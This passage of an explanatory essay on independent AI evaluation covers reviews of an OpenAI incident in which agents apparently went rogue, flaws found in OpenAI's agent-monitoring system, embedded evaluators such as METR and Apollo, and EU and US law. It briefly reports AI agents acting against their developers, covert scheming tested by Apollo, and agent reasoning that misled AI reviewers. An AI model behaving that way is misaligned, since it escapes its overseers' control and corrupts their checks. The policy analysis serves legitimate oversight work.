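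OpenAI chose the scope of the review, which mainly covered one week in July and left out the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers had two days on site at first. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

One person would have needed nearly 1,200 hours to read the messages and files alone, at a minute each, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that its output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called it "very credulous". The AI was similar to the models under investigation, and the rogue agents' reasoning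 often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators worked outside the builders' organisation, but some of their tools could have led both groups to miss the same problems.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. But METR could state on the first page that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, and the admission is good evidence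 that a reviewer who takes no fee can still have something to lose.

A second review at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, had tighter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Publishing only a summary is defensible here, because details of a security flaw can help attackers. Leaving the repairs unchecked is harder to defend. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. A contract for such a review could include a return visit to check the repairs.

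### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees willing to explain what the files mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's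 commitment to safety* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

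Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company hasn't published its evidence, though it may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private. Both accounts could be partly true, if an employee broke a rule on confidential files that the company would have overlooked in someone less critical of it. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have an outside lawyer examine the evidence in private and publish only the conclusion. Meanwhile, an OpenAI engineer who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has a strong reason to say nothing.

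California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients. As developers come to rely on embedded evaluators, an employee who warns one may therefore have less protection than one who goes to the government.

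### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they covered.

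Most outside evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. In the lowest, SecureBio and others do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

This looks close to AAL-2. It also does well on most of the six parts of independence, since the evaluators have their own employer, tools as good as the insiders' and freedom to publish, but it is weak on tenure. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. Gyges (2026)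 argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Companies have reasons to be cautious with outside evaluators. An evaluator who works with several developers could reveal one company's secrets to another, which is why the METR team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Evaluators are also targets for theft. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

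### What OpenAI has agreed since

In September, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. They included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
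| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs confirmation to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Watching training from inside the model, to find faults and fix them | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

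Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells the team something important, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, the team can report the refusal. This is a fair compromise between protecting secrets and preventing a cover-up, as long as employees talk to the team.

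If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these arrangements over time.

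In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of the four assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

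By early December, Apollo was complaining. Alex Meinke, who leads its research, said OpenAI read the agreement as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's right to describe its limits seems to be working, since outsiders now know that if Apollo finds nothing wrong, the finding will cover little beyond that part of training.

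### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from AI companies, which avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old audit system, in which the polluting plant paid its auditor. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR says its funding comes from foundations, individuals and a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

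But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. It also needs their permission to study unreleased models. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

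The AEF-1 standard includes questions about conflicts of interest, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also points out that no such standard can stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

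Commercial firms have more ordinary conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell its AI to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this as a possible conflict.

Developers could pay into a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, and a third party could assign evaluators to them. The fund would have to guarantee evaluators access as well as fees, because an evaluator who was paid by the fund but had no right to return would still have to please the developer.

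### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the assessment of AI systems it classes as high-risk between developers and outside assessors called notified bodies. Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems in most of the listed areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A developer of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, can do so only if it has followed recognised standards in full; otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the reviews that already exist for those products.

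So a system that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants needs no outside reviewer, and the invoice agent probably isn't on the list. According to the Act's introductory text, lawmakers limited outside review, at least at first, because certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. The Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a system's remote identification of a person, such as a match between a face in a crowd and a watchlist, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The word "separately" should exclude the primed checks that nurses do, but one of the two may be the system's operator, and both may be looking at the same blurred photograph. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

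The most capable general-purpose models come under separate articles of the EU AI Act. Their developers must test them for systemic risk but may do so internally. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further on outside review. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. That exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company may also qualify for it by offering terms too poor to attract anyone suitable.

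### What American law requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe how they use outside assessors, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They don't have to use outside assessors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives nobody the power to block a release. Its most useful effect on self-approval may be that companies face some legal risk if they break their published promises.

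New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

California also passed a law on AI auditors in September 2026. But rules for auditors help only when developers hire one, and that autumn NPR reported that no law yet required an outside evaluation.

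Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would together create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it has had some effect, though a company could keep the pledge by hiring one friendly firm for a week.

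| Measure | Binding? | Does it scale with harm? | Outside review before release | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | By type of use | For some biometric systems and products | Notified bodies, and national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | More duties for systemic risk | Optional | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Covers systemic risk only | Yes, with two exceptions | Nobody beyond the Act |
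| California's SB 53 | Yes | Main duties fall on the largest developers | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Optional | Nobody |
| FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills | Not unless Congress passes them | Shutdown is for dangerous models | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| White House accord | No | Not in the pledge on evaluators | Pledged, with no minimum | Nobody |

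American authorities mostly act after an incident. In the week of OpenAI's November announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits can discourage carelessness by punishing it, but they can't bring back model weights that have already been published.

### Amodei's proposals and the objections

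In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws that would make several of these voluntary steps compulsory for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training that looked too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

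The waiting period places review when it is most useful, before a flaw can pass into the next model. But it would help only if evaluators had access from the first day. If METR spent 60 days negotiating for data, the developer would lose two months and learn little.

Critics say voluntary outside review is too weak. Gyges complains that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, an objection that would be much weaker if the law guaranteed access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. The mandate would need to set a minimum length and scope for evaluations, since otherwise the access it guaranteed could last only four days.

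The opposite complaint is that the plan favours the companies that propose it too much. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Anthropic can meet a rule that requires expensive audits more easily than a start-up can, and a rule modelled on Anthropic's current practice would cost Anthropic the least. Lawmakers could limit this advantage by applying the duties only to the most capable models, as SB 53 tries to do with its thresholds, and by having people outside the industry write the standards. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the details, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

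The practical objection is that there are too few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, points out that anyone with enough expertise has probably encountered the people they would assess. Strict independence rules would shrink this small pool further. A law that took effect at once might therefore produce hurried reviews by unqualified firms, which could be worse than no reviews if executives relied on them. But steady demand would give people a reason to enter the profession, so a law could start with the few developers at the frontier and cover more as the number of evaluators grew.

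### Is the government independent?

Giving the government a veto would replace one conflict of interest with another. A government buys AI for its armed forces and offices, collects taxes from its own AI companies, and wants them to stay ahead of foreign ones. Officials may approve a dangerous model because it is useful to them, or refuse a safe one because its developer has criticised the president. A company that fears such retaliation may be less candid with inspectors.

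Experience partly supports this worry. The FAA is a public authority that can refuse approval, but it let Boeing's employees do most of the approval work on the 737 MAX. NASA's leaders are also public officials, and for years they left their safety staff dependent on the shuttle programme for funding. A government without its own experts will end up asking the developer's experts.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. They propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. This adds distance from politicians but doesn't remove their influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting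 board's members and has replaced its chair after changes of president.

The people at risk can vote out an elected government, but not a company or a private evaluator. That gives governments a better claim to decide how much danger the public should bear, though not to judge whether a test was sound. A law could divide these decisions accordingly by letting accredited evaluators publish their findings without official approval and giving a public authority the power to block a launch. An official who allowed a launch against the evaluators' advice would then have to defend the decision in public.
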